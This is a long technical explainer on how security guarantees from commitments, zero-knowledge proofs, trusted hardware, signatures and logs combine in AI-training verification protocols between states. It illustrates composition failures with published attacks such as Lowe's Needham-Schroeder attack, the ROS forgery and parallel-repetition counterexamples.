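# Composition of security guarantees in multi-component AI verification protocols

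## What is being combined, and what does a proof about one part promise?

An AI verification protocol is a procedure in which a Prover gives a Verifier evidence about how the Prover trained or ran an AI model. The Prover here is usually a state that may cheat, and the Verifier is usually a rival state or an inspectorate. The Verifier wants more than the Prover's word, but the Prover does not want to hand over its model weights, data or code. Cryptographers and chip designers have tools for parts of this problem, and most proposals use several because each tool can establish only a narrow claim. A tool with its own security claim is called a Component, and composition means running Components together.

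Researchers usually establish the security of one component at a time, but that guarantee does not automatically extend to the whole system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper on six layers of verification, notes that researchers have explored many mechanisms but are much less clear on how to combine them without creating new weaknesses.

### The tools, and whom each one guards against

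A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. Any change to the file changes the digest, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same digest. Even the party who made the file should therefore be unable to replace it with another that matches. The digest doesn't show who made the file or whether its contents are true.

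A digital signature identifies who signed a message. The signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the common security goal as preventing an attacker who has seen many signed messages from signing a new one. This protects against outsiders, but it does not stop the key holder from signing a false statement or anyone from copying an old signed message into a new setting.

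A Commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data so that nobody can change it later. It protects the Prover by revealing nothing about the data (hiding), and it protects the Verifier by preventing the Prover from later opening it to different data (binding). A Commitment to a training set does not show that the Prover trained on that set, because the Prover can commit to noise.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a Verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be that hidden weights matching a public Commitment produced a given output. The proof then protects the Verifier from a false claim by the Prover and keeps the weights secret from the Verifier. It covers only what the Prover and Verifier have written into the statement. In many current systems it also exposes the model's architecture, because the architecture is part of the computation being proved.

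A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Remote attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which code runs on it. Typically, the chip hashes the code it has loaded and signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Such a statement can show that a machine has loaded the expected model and that nobody has tampered with the code, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026. But the Verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and their handling of keys. Today's implementations also offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which is a problem when the Prover owns the building that houses the chip.

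The last tool is the append-only log, a public list that an operator can add to but that nobody should be able to remove entries from unnoticed. The operator regularly publishes a digest covering all entries so far, and a reader who kept yesterday's digest can check that today's list extends yesterday's. This guards against later rewriting but not against false entries, and readers who never compare digests with each other cannot tell whether the operator has shown them all the same list.

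### Soundness, with numbers

Soundness means that a Verifier accepts a false statement with at most a small stated probability, called the soundness error. A classroom example shows where this probability comes from. The Prover claims that two balls have different colours, and the Verifier is colour-blind. The Verifier holds one ball in each hand, hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The Prover then says whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the Prover is always right. If the colours are the same, the Prover can only guess, and is right half the time.

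So one round has a soundness error of 1/2. After twenty sequential rounds, each with a fresh toss, the error is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. The Verifier still does not know which ball is which colour, so the protocol is also zero-knowledge.

The figure bounds the chance that a false statement passes, not the chance that an accepted statement is false, which also depends on how often the Prover lies. It also applies to only one statement. If a Prover makes 10,000 false statements, each facing its own twenty rounds, the chance that at least one passes is just under 1 per cent. A long training run, proved step by step, can easily contain that many statements.

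Proving that a statement is true can also be worthless if the Prover need not know the data that makes it true. Balan and colleagues give the example of SHA-256 applied to 257-bit inputs. There are twice as many inputs as digests, so some inputs must share a digest, and anyone can prove that such a pair exists without being able to name one. A Verifier of AI training will usually want knowledge soundness, which means that whoever produces an accepted proof must know the data that makes the statement true. Many practical systems offer soundness or knowledge soundness only against a Prover with limited computing power, and cryptographers call their proofs arguments.

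### What the proof takes for granted

If there is a mirror in the room with the coloured balls, the Prover can see every swap and answer correctly whatever the colours are. The protocol is the same and its theorem is still true, but the theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the Prover cannot see the Verifier's hands. Every security proof assumes a model that specifies who holds which keys, who chooses the random values, what an attacker can observe, and what else is running.

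That last assumption is probably the easiest to overlook. Canetti's 2006 tutorial, *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, illustrates it with a key exchange, a protocol in which two parties agree on a secret key. The example starts with a secure key exchange and adds an instruction that a party who receives a message must answer "yes" if it contains the correct key and "no" otherwise. On its own, the altered protocol is as safe as the original, because an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the key. Then one party uses the key to encrypt an order that is either "buy" or "sell", by adding the key to the message bit by bit. The attacker intercepts the ciphertext, subtracts "buy" from it, and sends the result back as a message of the key exchange. If the answer is "yes", the order was "buy" and the attacker now holds the key. If it is "no", the order was "sell". The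 attack succeeds even though the encryption method is perfectly secure for a key used once, because the altered key exchange was secure only as long as nobody used the key.

One could instead analyse the whole system as a single protocol. Canetti considers this impractical for large systems, and it gives no adequate guarantee for open ones, since somebody may add a new protocol after the analysis. These problems motivate definitions such as universal composability (UC), under which a protocol stays secure when it runs alongside arbitrary others.

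### Ways of combining

Canetti's tutorial distinguishes types of composition partly by timing. In sequential composition, one run finishes before the next begins. In nested composition, a run may pause while another runs from start to finish inside it, as when a program calls a subroutine. In parallel composition, several runs proceed in step, so all of them complete round one before any starts round two. In concurrent composition, messages from different runs interleave in any order, and the attacker may choose the order. Sequential and parallel composition are special cases of concurrent composition.

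Even sequential composition requires coordination, because no party may start a new run while others are still finishing the old one. Rival states checking many data centres at once could hardly guarantee this, so concurrent composition seems the prudent assumption for AI verification unless the treaty text and the equipment both enforce a stricter order.

Two runs can share keys or state, such as a signing key, random value or counter, even if they take place a year apart. A security proof that assumes each run has its own does not cover these runs.

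### A running example

The following system is an illustration, and no state operates it. Suppose a state has promised to train a large model only with a declared program, on data that has passed through a declared safety filter. It saves the model's weights at 1,001 points during training, called checkpoints. It then does four things:

1. It publishes a Commitment to each checkpoint and to the data used between each pair of checkpoints.
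2. For each of the 1,000 intervals, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows weights and data matching the Commitments, and that the declared program turns the earlier checkpoint into the later one.
3. It has a TEE attest to the code that ran, including the data filter, which the proofs leave out because proving it would cost too much.
4. It publishes digests of all this material in an append-only log, which the Verifier reads.

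Some proof systems also need a common reference string (CRS), a set of public parameters that a trusted setup produces once and every later proof uses. The parts then exchange the following.

| What passes | From | To | What the receiver takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments to checkpoints and data | Training system | Proof generator, log | The committed weights and data are the real ones |
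| Secret values that open the Commitments | Training system | Proof generator | They are fresh and no other part leaks them |
| CRS | Trusted setup | Proof generator, Verifier | Nobody kept the secrets behind it |
| A random challenge | Verifier | TEE | It is new, and belongs to this session |
| Signed digest of the code | TEE | Verifier, log | The chip is genuine and is the declared machine |
| Proofs, or their digests | Proof generator | Verifier, log | They concern this model and this run |
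| Latest digest of the log | Log operator | Verifier | Other inspectors see the same one |

A cheating state can satisfy every row as written. It runs the approved filter in the TEE once, on a throwaway dataset, and keeps the attestation. Then it trains the real model on unfiltered data, commits to that data, and proves that the declared program turned each checkpoint into the next. The proofs are valid, the attestation is genuine and the log is intact, but the Verifier's intended conclusion, that this model was trained only on filtered data, is false.

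The missing property is evidence binding, a cryptographic tie between a piece of evidence and the exact session, machine and statement it is meant to support. Here, the filter inside the TEE could itself compute the Commitment to its output, and the chip could sign that Commitment together with the code digest. The Verifier would then check that the same Commitment appears in the training proof.

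### What exists today

Balan and colleagues describe the same problem for commercial AI. Their framework divides the life of a model into six stages: checking raw data, processing it, training, evaluation, inference (running the finished model) and unlearning (removing the influence of particular data). Each stage would check the outputs and Commitments of the one before, do its work, commit to the results, and prove that it did all this correctly. They prefer this chain to a single proof of everything, which would need redesigning for new architectures and would prove the training again for every answer the model gives.

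In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no implementation of the whole chain, and the links between proofs were the weak point. A proof of training shows only that some honestly trained model exists, and a proof of inference shows only that some model gives this output. Showing that both proofs are about the same model is harder than comparing two digests, because the proof systems often round the model's numbers differently. But Balan and colleagues point to ZKAUDIT, a system that links training and inference proofs directly, with audits costing from $108 to $8,456 depending on the question asked.

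*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype closer to the running example. It commits to the data, proves each training step, folds the step proofs into one final proof, and optionally adds TEE attestation. Each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps one at a time would take roughly two to three and a half days. The final proof is about 4 to 6 megabytes and takes under 200 milliseconds to check. But the prototype fine-tunes only a small set of weights added to an existing model, which takes far less computation than training a frontier model from the start.

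At frontier scale, the individual components still fall short of what a treaty would need. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no product for zero-knowledge proofs of inference among the four vendors it examined, and attributes this to the computation needed to generate proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds with a lighter method that relies on statistical properties of a model's internal activations, but it does not cover training. The AViD account judges current hardware implementations mostly impractical for models whose weights fill several terabytes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation cloud companies sell and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

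No full verification stack operates between rival states, so evidence about how such combinations fail has to come mostly from other fields, especially internet protocols, blockchains and nuclear arms control.

Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November. According to the US Treasury secretary, the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. These steps do not include verification, although IFP, a US think tank, has recommended using the dialogue to prepare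 for it.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat the question most directly in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. They ask how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three approaches they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They present the three as complementary, so a real arrangement would probably combine them. They also say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

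Some designs avoid heavy cryptography. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes equipment that rival states could add quickly to existing data centres. Network taps would support a check that workloads ran as declared, and two sets of computers, one trusted by the Prover and one by the Verifier, would recompute the work and compare results. This is also a composition, because agreement between the two sets of computers is worth little unless they recompute the same work that passed through the taps.

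## How can a protocol that is safe alone fail when sessions overlap?

Composition can fail even when a system contains only one protocol, because a party may have two runs of it open at once. The best-known example is a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 to let two parties confirm each other's identity over a network. In 1995 Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, found that an intruder could impersonate somebody else by running two sessions at the same time.

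### A message without a name

The full protocol has seven messages. Four fetch public keys from a trusted server, and the other three do the authentication. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, leaves out the four that fetch keys by assuming that everyone already has the right ones. Below, {x}K means the message x encrypted with the public key K, so that only the owner of K can read it. Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that A and B generate for a single run.

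1. A → B: {Na, A}Kb
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka
3. A → B: {Nb}Kb

Only B can read message 1, so A concludes that whoever returns Na is B. B likewise concludes that whoever returns Nb is A, because only A can read message 2. *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack*, a teaching note from the French laboratory LORIA, lists two intended properties: A sent the last message that B receives, and only A and B know Nb.

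Both properties fail if the intruder, I, is an ordinary user of the network with its own key. The attack starts when A opens a genuine session with I.

| Step | Session 1: A and I | Session 2: I, posing as A, and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → I: {Na, A}Ki | |
| 2 | | I → B: {Na, A}Kb |
| 3 | | B → A, intercepted by I: {Na, Nb}Ka |
| 4 | I → A: {Na, Nb}Ka | |
| 5 | A → I: {Nb}Ki | |
| 6 | | I → B: {Nb}Kb |

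The intruder cannot read B's reply in step 3, because only A has the key. But A is waiting for a message of exactly this form from the intruder. So the intruder forwards the reply, and A decrypts it and sends back Nb in a form that the intruder can read. B now believes that it is talking to A. If B is a bank, Lowe notes, the intruder can then order a transfer of £1,000 from A's account to its own.

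The second message of the protocol does not include B's name. Lowe's repair adds it, so B sends {B, Na, Nb}Ka. When the intruder forwards this message, A sees B's name where it expects I's and stops. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) used an automated checker to find the attack and verify the repaired protocol for a small system, then proved that the result extends to systems of any size.

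The attacker does not break the encryption in this attack, and A and B both follow the protocol. Analyzing one session between two honest parties would reveal no flaw.

### Two games of chess

An even simpler attack needs no cryptography. Stanford's *Computation for Puzzles and Games* (2022) presents it as a puzzle in which a poor player challenges ten chess grandmasters at once, takes White in half the games, and claims to be able to win or draw at least half of them. The challenger pairs each game as Black with a game as White, waits for the grandmaster's first move on the Black board, and plays the same move on the White board. The challenger then copies the reply back to the first board and keeps relaying moves this way. The two grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the challenger either draws both games or wins one and loses the other.

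Beth and Desmedt (1990), in *Identification Tokens*, considered the chess problem for identification protocols, where an attacker relays challenges and responses instead of moves. A machine without the declared chip could pass an attestation check in the same way, by forwarding the Verifier's challenge to a machine that has one. According to Richardson and Kilian (1999), in *On the Concurrent Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Beth and Desmedt's defence works if the parties have precisely synchronised clocks and relaying forces the attacker to delay its answers.

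Each grandmaster correctly believes that a strong player chose the moves and is mistaken only about who that player is. Likewise, when a proof is relayed, the statement is true and somebody knows the secret behind it, but the Verifier does not learn whether that is the party it is communicating with.

### What overlap does to the Prover's secrets

Both attacks leave someone with a false belief. Overlap can also harm an honest Prover by revealing what a zero-knowledge proof should hide. The theorems about these two harms differ greatly, so it helps to consider them separately.

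Cryptographers define zero knowledge with a simulator, an algorithm that does not know the Prover's secret but produces conversations that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. If the Verifier could have generated the whole conversation alone, it learns nothing from it except that the statement is true.

The original 1980s definition of zero knowledge does not guarantee safety even when a protocol is run twice in a row. Goldreich and Krawczyk prove this in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* with a contrived protocol. It uses a set of strings that look random and that no efficient algorithm can find. The Verifier sends a string. If the string is in the set, the Prover reveals a secret, and otherwise the Prover replies with a random member of the set. One run is safe because the Verifier has almost no chance of sending a string in the set, and the reply looks random.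 In a second run, the Verifier can send that reply back, and the Prover will reveal the secret.

The standard remedy is a stronger definition, called auxiliary-input zero knowledge. It requires the simulation to work no matter what information the Verifier starts with, including everything it saw in earlier runs. Goldreich and Oren (1994) proved that protocols meeting this definition remain zero knowledge under sequential composition.

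It does not survive parallel composition. Goldreich and Krawczyk show this with two protocols that share a large numbered family of such sets:

- In one protocol, the Prover announces a random number i, and later reveals a secret if the Verifier can produce a member of set i.
- In the other, the Verifier names a number j, and the Prover replies with a random member of set j.

Each protocol is zero-knowledge on its own, even under the stronger definition. When they run in parallel, the Verifier waits to receive i in one protocol, requests a member of set i in the other, and sends that member back in the first. If the protocols run one after the other, this attack fails because the Verifier either has to request a member before it knows which set it will need or receives one too late to use it.

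*Composition of zero-knowledge proofs with efficient provers* shows that two parallel copies of a protocol can leak even when the Prover is efficient rather than computationally unlimited, provided that secure key agreement exists. But the protocols in these counterexamples are artificial, so the counterexamples rule out a general theorem without showing that any protocol in practical use leaks.

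### Why the simulator gets stuck

For more natural protocols, the difficulty is proving that they are safe. Many zero-knowledge proofs have three moves: the Prover sends a Commitment, the Verifier sends the result of a coin toss as a challenge, and the Prover answers. The simulator does not know the secret, so it can prepare an answer to only one of the two challenges. It guesses the challenge, sends a Commitment that fits the guess, and waits for the Verifier's challenge. If the guess was wrong, it rewinds the Verifier, which means restoring it to its state before the Commitment, and tries again. This takes two tries on average. A real Prover cannot rewind a real Verifier, so it cannot use this trick to cheat.

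Dwork, Naor and Sahai, in *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge*, studied what happens when a malicious Verifier controls the order of messages across many sessions. Rosen and shelat credit them with observing that some schedules force a naive simulator to take exponential time. Suppose the Verifier withholds its challenge in each session until the next session is complete, and lets each challenge depend on everything it has seen so far. If the simulator guesses the challenge in session 1 wrong, it must go back to a point before session 2 began and redo all the sessions nested inside. With two tries at each level, k nested sessions take about 2^k tries, which is more than a billion for thirty sessions.

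Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by using timing. They assume a limit on how far the attacker can distort the parties' clocks. Under this limit, if one party waits for a time α and another starts later and waits for a longer time β, the second must finish later. Delays and time limits then rule out the dangerous schedules, and four rounds are enough. Rival states could perhaps agree on such limits for an inspection, but they would have to trust the clocks.

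Richardson and Kilian designed a protocol that works without clocks. The Verifier first commits to m random numbers. For each number in turn, the Prover commits to a guess and the Verifier then reveals the number. At the end, the Prover proves in zero knowledge that either the original statement is true or one of the guesses was right. If each number has q bits, a real Prover guesses right at least once with probability at most m/2^q, which is negligible for large q. The simulator, however, can see a number, rewind, and commit to the right guess. It needs to do this for only one of the m numbers, so it can choose a point where rewinding destroys little other work.

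More rounds therefore make the simulation easier, and *Constant-Round Concurrent Zero-knowledge from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, by Chung, Lin and Pass, summarizes the work on how many are needed. Richardson and Kilian needed about n^ε rounds, where n is the security parameter and ε can be any positive constant. Later work reduced this to about log² n and then to about log n. Canetti, Kilian, Petrank and Rosen had meanwhile proved that about log n rounds are necessary, so the upper and lower bounds nearly match.

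That lower bound applies only to black-box simulators, which run the Verifier's program without looking at its code. Chung and colleagues also use the code and achieve a constant number of rounds, but their result relies on a strong assumption about obfuscation, which scrambles programs to hide how they work while still letting them run. They also acknowledge that all the classic protocols may already be safe in concurrent use. The log n bound therefore limits only one method of proving security, and a protocol with fewer rounds does not necessarily leak. A state protecting valuable model weights would probably still want a proof of security.

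### Why false acceptance is a different problem

Overlap does much less damage to soundness than to zero-knowledge. Dwork and colleagues say that concurrent runs remain proofs even where they stop being zero-knowledge. Micali and Reyzin explain in *Soundness in the Public-Key Model* that this is because the Verifier in an ordinary interactive proof has no secrets other than its fresh coin tosses.

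Suppose a Prover could get a false statement past at least one of k such Verifiers by interleaving its sessions with them. The Prover could then pick one session at random to run with a real Verifier and simulate the other k − 1 Verifiers itself, tossing their coins for them. If the original attack succeeded with probability p, the new one would succeed with probability at least p/k. The soundness error bounds the success probability of any single-session attack, so k overlapping sessions can multiply that error by at most k, just as k separate attempts can. With an error of 2^−100 per session, a million overlapping sessions give the Prover a chance of at most about 2^−80.

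The argument fails if the Verifiers share a secret, because the Prover can no longer imitate them. Micali and Reyzin show, under a standard assumption, that when Verifiers have a long-lived secret key, a protocol can be sound in sequential sessions but unsound in concurrent ones.

Suppose the Verifier's equipment signs any number the Prover sends, as a receipt. It then sends a random number of its own and accepts at once if the Prover returns a valid signature on it. This is safe when sessions run one at a time, because the random number arrives after the signing step and the next session uses a new one. With two sessions open, the Prover can take the random number from session 1, submit it for signing in session 2, and return the signature in session 1. The Verifier then accepts a signature its own equipment made, much as A decrypted a message for the intruder in Lowe's attack.

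Inspection teams that generate their own randomness and share no keys or state can check a data centre at the same time without weakening the soundness of their proofs. If the teams share a signing key, soundness needs a separate argument.

### Two states that commit in turn

Copying can do harm even when nobody shares a secret. Suppose two states agree to declare how many AI chips they own. To stop either from adjusting its figure to the other's, both publish a Commitment first and then reveal their numbers. State A commits first. A common form of Commitment to a number m is C = g^m × h^r, where r is random and g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group.

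State B cannot learn m from C, but it can multiply C by g to get g^(m+1) × h^r, a valid Commitment to m + 1. When A reveals m and r, B reveals m + 1 and r. B has then declared one chip more than A, although it did not know A's figure when it committed. Hiding and binding both held, because the Commitment hid A's number until A revealed it, and B could not change its own number afterwards. The trick fails if B has to open first, because B does not yet know what it committed to.

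Cryptographers call such a Commitment malleable. With a non-malleable one, seeing A's Commitment doesn't help B commit to a number related to A's. B can still republish C itself, so exact copies need a separate rule, usually one that ties each Commitment to the name of the party making it.

Writing the name inside a malleable Commitment would not work. If the name takes up the leading digits of m, B can change it by multiplication as easily as it changed the number. Lowe's repair has a similar limit. Lowe conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe against attacks that do not exploit properties of the encryption method. If an outsider could change B's name to I's inside the encrypted message without reading it, the forwarded message would pass A's check again.

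Richardson and Kilian use different types of Commitment in the two directions to prevent the same trick, because a Prover who could commit to the Verifier's own hidden number would always guess right. Barak, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2006), in *Concurrent Non-Malleable Zero Knowledge*, constructed the first zero-knowledge argument that is both concurrent and non-malleable without a trusted setup. It works for every statement in NP, the class of statements with proofs that a computer can check quickly. Their simulator recovers the secret data behind each statement a cheating party proves, which rules out proofs borrowed from another session.

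### Forging a signature with 256 open sessions

A blind signature lets a user get a signature on a message that the signer never sees, which is useful for digital cash and anonymous credentials. A user who completes 256 sessions should get at most 256 signatures. In 2021, Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues showed in *On the (in)security of ROS* that a user who has all 256 sessions open at once can get 257 signatures from a well-known scheme, Schnorr blind signatures, by solving a mathematical problem called ROS.

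The signer has a secret key x and a public key X = xG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Session i has three steps:

1. The signer picks a secret random number rᵢ and sends Rᵢ = rᵢG.
2. The user sends a challenge cᵢ, which is a hash of Rᵢ and the message. (An honest user also disguises these values, but an attacker need not bother.)
3. The signer replies with sᵢ = rᵢ + cᵢx.

A signature on a message m is a pair (R, s) for which sG = R + cX, where c is the hash of R and m. These equations are linear, so the attacker can multiply each session's equation by a weight wᵢ and add the results. Then s′ = Σwᵢsᵢ is a correct reply for the point R′ = ΣwᵢRᵢ and the challenge c′ = Σwᵢcᵢ. To forge a signature on a new message m′, the attacker only has to make c′ equal the hash of R′ and m′.

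The attacker collects every Rᵢ before it sends any challenge. For each session, numbered from 0 to 255, it prepares two messages, which give two possible challenges, cᵢ and dᵢ. It sets the weight wᵢ to 2^i / (dᵢ − cᵢ), so that switching session i from cᵢ to dᵢ raises the weighted sum of the challenges by 2^i. Then it computes the hash it must match, subtracts the weighted sum of all the cᵢ, and writes the difference in binary. It sends dᵢ in each session whose bit is 1 and cᵢ in the rest. If the difference were 5, or 101 in binary, it would switch only sessions 0 and 2. It finishes all 256 sessions in the normal way and computes the extra signature from the replies.

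With fewer sessions the attacker has to combine this method with an older search algorithm. Benhamouda and colleagues give these costs for 256-bit curves:

| Sessions open at once | Approximate work for one forgery |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2^55 steps |
| 128 | 2^32 steps |
| 197 | 2^20 steps |
| 256 | A few seconds on an ordinary computer |

The older algorithm alone would need about 2^39 steps for 197 sessions. 256 sessions is not many, given that large web servers handle more than 10 million connections at a time.

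The attack fails if the signer finishes each session before opening the next. The attacker must then send its challenge in session 0 before it sees R₁. By the time it knows every Rᵢ and can compute the hash, it has only one challenge left to choose. Benhamouda and colleagues cite a proof that the scheme is unforgeable in sequential use, in an idealised model that restricts how an attacker may compute. A later proof in the same kind of model covers two sessions open at once.

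Earlier security proofs for several of the affected schemes covered only sequential use or a small number of open sessions, so the attack does not contradict them. But it breaks the security claims of CoSi, which lets several parties sign a message together. An attacker who controls one of two signers can open 256 sessions with the other and produce a joint signature on a message the other never agreed to sign. Two states that countersigned inspection records with such a scheme would be exposed to this forgery.

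The original version of FROST, a scheme in which a group of key holders signs jointly, had the same weakness. Its designers changed it in July 2020 so that each signer's contribution depends on a hash of everything the signers committed to in that session. Like Lowe's added name, this prevents a value produced for one session from being useful in another. Benhamouda and colleagues suggest sequential signing as the easiest countermeasure for Schnorr blind signatures. An inspectorate with one signing device could probably enforce this more easily than a busy web service.

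Some blind signature schemes, including CSI-Otter, Blaze+ and BlindOR, escaped the ROS attack because they use different mathematics. An attack in a paper announced by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) breaks all three when sessions run concurrently. It works because these schemes repeat an identification protocol many times in parallel to reduce the soundness error.

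## Does repeating a check many times in parallel make cheating rarer?

Running many copies of a protocol in parallel takes no more rounds of communication than running one, so it looks like an efficient way to reduce the soundness error. If one check passes a false statement with probability e, then k independent checks should all pass it with probability e^k. With e = 1/2 and k = 40, that is about one in a trillion.

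When the copies run one after another, like the rounds with the coloured balls, the errors do multiply, because the Prover's chance in the next copy is still at most e, whatever happened in the earlier ones. But each copy needs fresh coin tosses. Pietrzak and Wikström (2007), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, give the example of a Verifier that holds one secret bit and accepts if the Prover names it. If every copy uses the same bit, a Prover who guesses right once is right every time, and the error stays at 1/2.

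In parallel repetition, the Verifier still tosses separate coins for each copy. But the Prover sees all k opening messages before it answers any of them, so its answer in copy 3 can depend on the question in copy 17.

In an interactive proof, which must resist even a Prover with unlimited computing power, this extra freedom doesn't help a single Prover. In a protocol that consists of a question, an answer and a verdict, once the questions are sent, the chance that each copy accepts depends only on that copy's question and answer. The chance that all copies accept is therefore a product with one factor per copy, and the Prover maximises it by giving the best answer in each copy separately. Averaged over the questions, each factor is at most e, so the product is at most e^k. For longer protocols, the same reasoning works backwards from the last answer.

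The argument assumes that one party sees all the questions and can work out the best answer to each. It fails if two provers each see only half of the questions, or if the Prover lacks the computing power to find the best answer.

### Two provers who cannot talk

A Verifier can learn more by questioning two provers separately and comparing their answers, as police do with suspects. In AI verification, the provers might be two data centres belonging to the same state, questioned at the same time about the same training run.

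*Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2013) describes a game of this type that Uriel Feige found in 1991, in which two parallel copies are no harder to win than one. The Verifier sends Alice a random bit u and Bob a random bit v. Each of them names one of the two players and a bit. They win if their answers match and the named player received that bit. If both name Alice, Bob has to guess u, so they win half the time, and no strategy does better.

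Now they play two games at once. Alice receives u₁ and u₂, and Bob receives v₁ and v₂. Both name Alice in game 1 and Bob in game 2. Alice gives u₁ as her bit in both games, and Bob gives v₂ in both. They win game 1 if v₂ equals u₁ and game 2 if u₁ equals v₂. These are the same condition, so they win or lose both games together. Their chance of winning each game is still 1/2, but their chance of winning both is 1/2 instead of 1/4.

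Ran Raz proved in 1998 that, for any two-player game that the players cannot always win, the chance of winning every copy eventually falls exponentially, but the rate can be much slower than e^k. Thomas Holenstein later derived a general bound, which Song (2026) quotes in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*. For n copies, the chance of winning them all is at most exp(−c × g³ × n / (1 + ℓ)), where g is the players' chance of losing one copy, ℓ measures the length of their answers, and c is an unspecified constant. If g halves, it takes eight times as many copies to get the same bound.

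The answer length affects the players' actual chance of winning, not just the proof. Holenstein's *Parallel repetition* cites games by Feige and Oleg Verbitsky in which the players win one copy with probability at most 3/4 but win all copies with probability at least 1/8, even as the number of copies grows with the number of possible answers. *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* (2009) recounts that Raz ruled out the hoped-for improvement from g³ to g, even for XOR games, where the verdict depends only on the sum of the players' answer bits.

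Work from 2026 extends the exponential decay to other settings. *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (Braverman and Minzer, 2026) proves it for XOR games with any number of players. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, an AI-generated proof from OpenAI established it for two players who share entangled quantum states, and Song has since improved the rate.

All these theorems assume that the provers are isolated, which is a strong assumption for two sites that belong to one government. Suruga (2026), in *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition*, shows how much a leak can help the provers. Provers who exchange c bits during the test could instead have guessed those bits beforehand, and they would have guessed right with probability 2^−c. So c bits can raise their chance of winning by a factor of at most 2^c, and ten leaked bits turn an error of 2^−40 into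 2^−30 at worst. Suruga also proves that each game has an exact threshold, in bits per copy, below which the chance of winning every copy still falls exponentially and slightly above which the provers can win every copy almost surely. An ordinary network cable between two data centres would probably carry far more than that, so inspectors would have to enforce the isolation themselves.

### A cheater with limited computing power

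Many practical proof systems are arguments, which assume a Prover with limited computing power. In *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* (1997), Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor proved that parallel repetition reduces the error exponentially for arguments of up to three messages, and constructed four-message arguments for which it fails completely. Before then, researchers seem to have taken it for granted that parallel repetition works for arguments too.

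In the simplest case, two copies of the check run in parallel. The Prover claims to hold the private key matching a public key. An encrypted message works like a locked safe, an image Haitner (2009) used in a talk on the subject.

1. The Verifier picks a random bit b, encrypts it together with a random string r, and sends the ciphertext B.
2. The Prover sends a ciphertext C, which must differ from B.
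3. The Verifier reveals b and r.
4. The Prover reveals the bit and the random string inside C. The Verifier accepts if they encrypt to C and the bit equals b.

An honest Prover decrypts B and encrypts the same bit again with a new random string. A cheater without the key has to choose a bit in step 2, before it learns b. It cannot turn B into a different ciphertext of the same bit, because the encryption is non-malleable, and the rule in step 2 forbids sending B back, so its chance of passing is 1/2.

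With two copies running in parallel, the cheater uses each copy's safe in the other:

| Step | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifier sends | B₁, containing b₁ | B₂, containing b₂ |
| 2. Cheater sends | B₂ | B₁ |
| 3. Verifier reveals | b₁ and r₁ | b₂ and r₂ |
| 4. Cheater reveals | b₂ and r₂ | b₁ and r₁ |
| Verifier accepts if | b₂ = b₁ | b₁ = b₂ |

The cheater never encrypts anything or learns the key. Both copies accept if the two bits match, and both reject otherwise. The four possible pairs of bits are equally likely, so the error is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for independent copies. If the copies ran in sequence, B₂ would not yet exist when the cheater had to answer in copy 1, so the attack would fail.

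Running forty copies of this protocol does make cheating rarer, but the cheater can pair them up and win with probability (1/2)^20, about one in a million instead of one in a trillion. Bellare and colleagues also built a version for any number of copies k chosen in advance, in which repetition doesn't help. In this version, the Prover replies with k − 1 ciphertexts, whose bits must add up to b (counting 1 + 1 as 0). The cheater sends each copy the ciphertexts from all the others. Every copy then accepts exactly when all k bits add up to 0, so the cheater still wins with probability 1/2.

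Pietrzak and Wikström found this example unconvincing, because the messages in each copy get longer as k grows, and a designer could run more copies than the protocol was built for. Their own eight-message protocol prevents that fix by letting the Prover choose the length of the list. The Prover sends only a hash of the list, with a short proof that it knows the contents. The protocol also uses numbers modulo 17 instead of bits. One copy has an error of 3/4, and no feasible number of parallel copies brings the error below 1/17.

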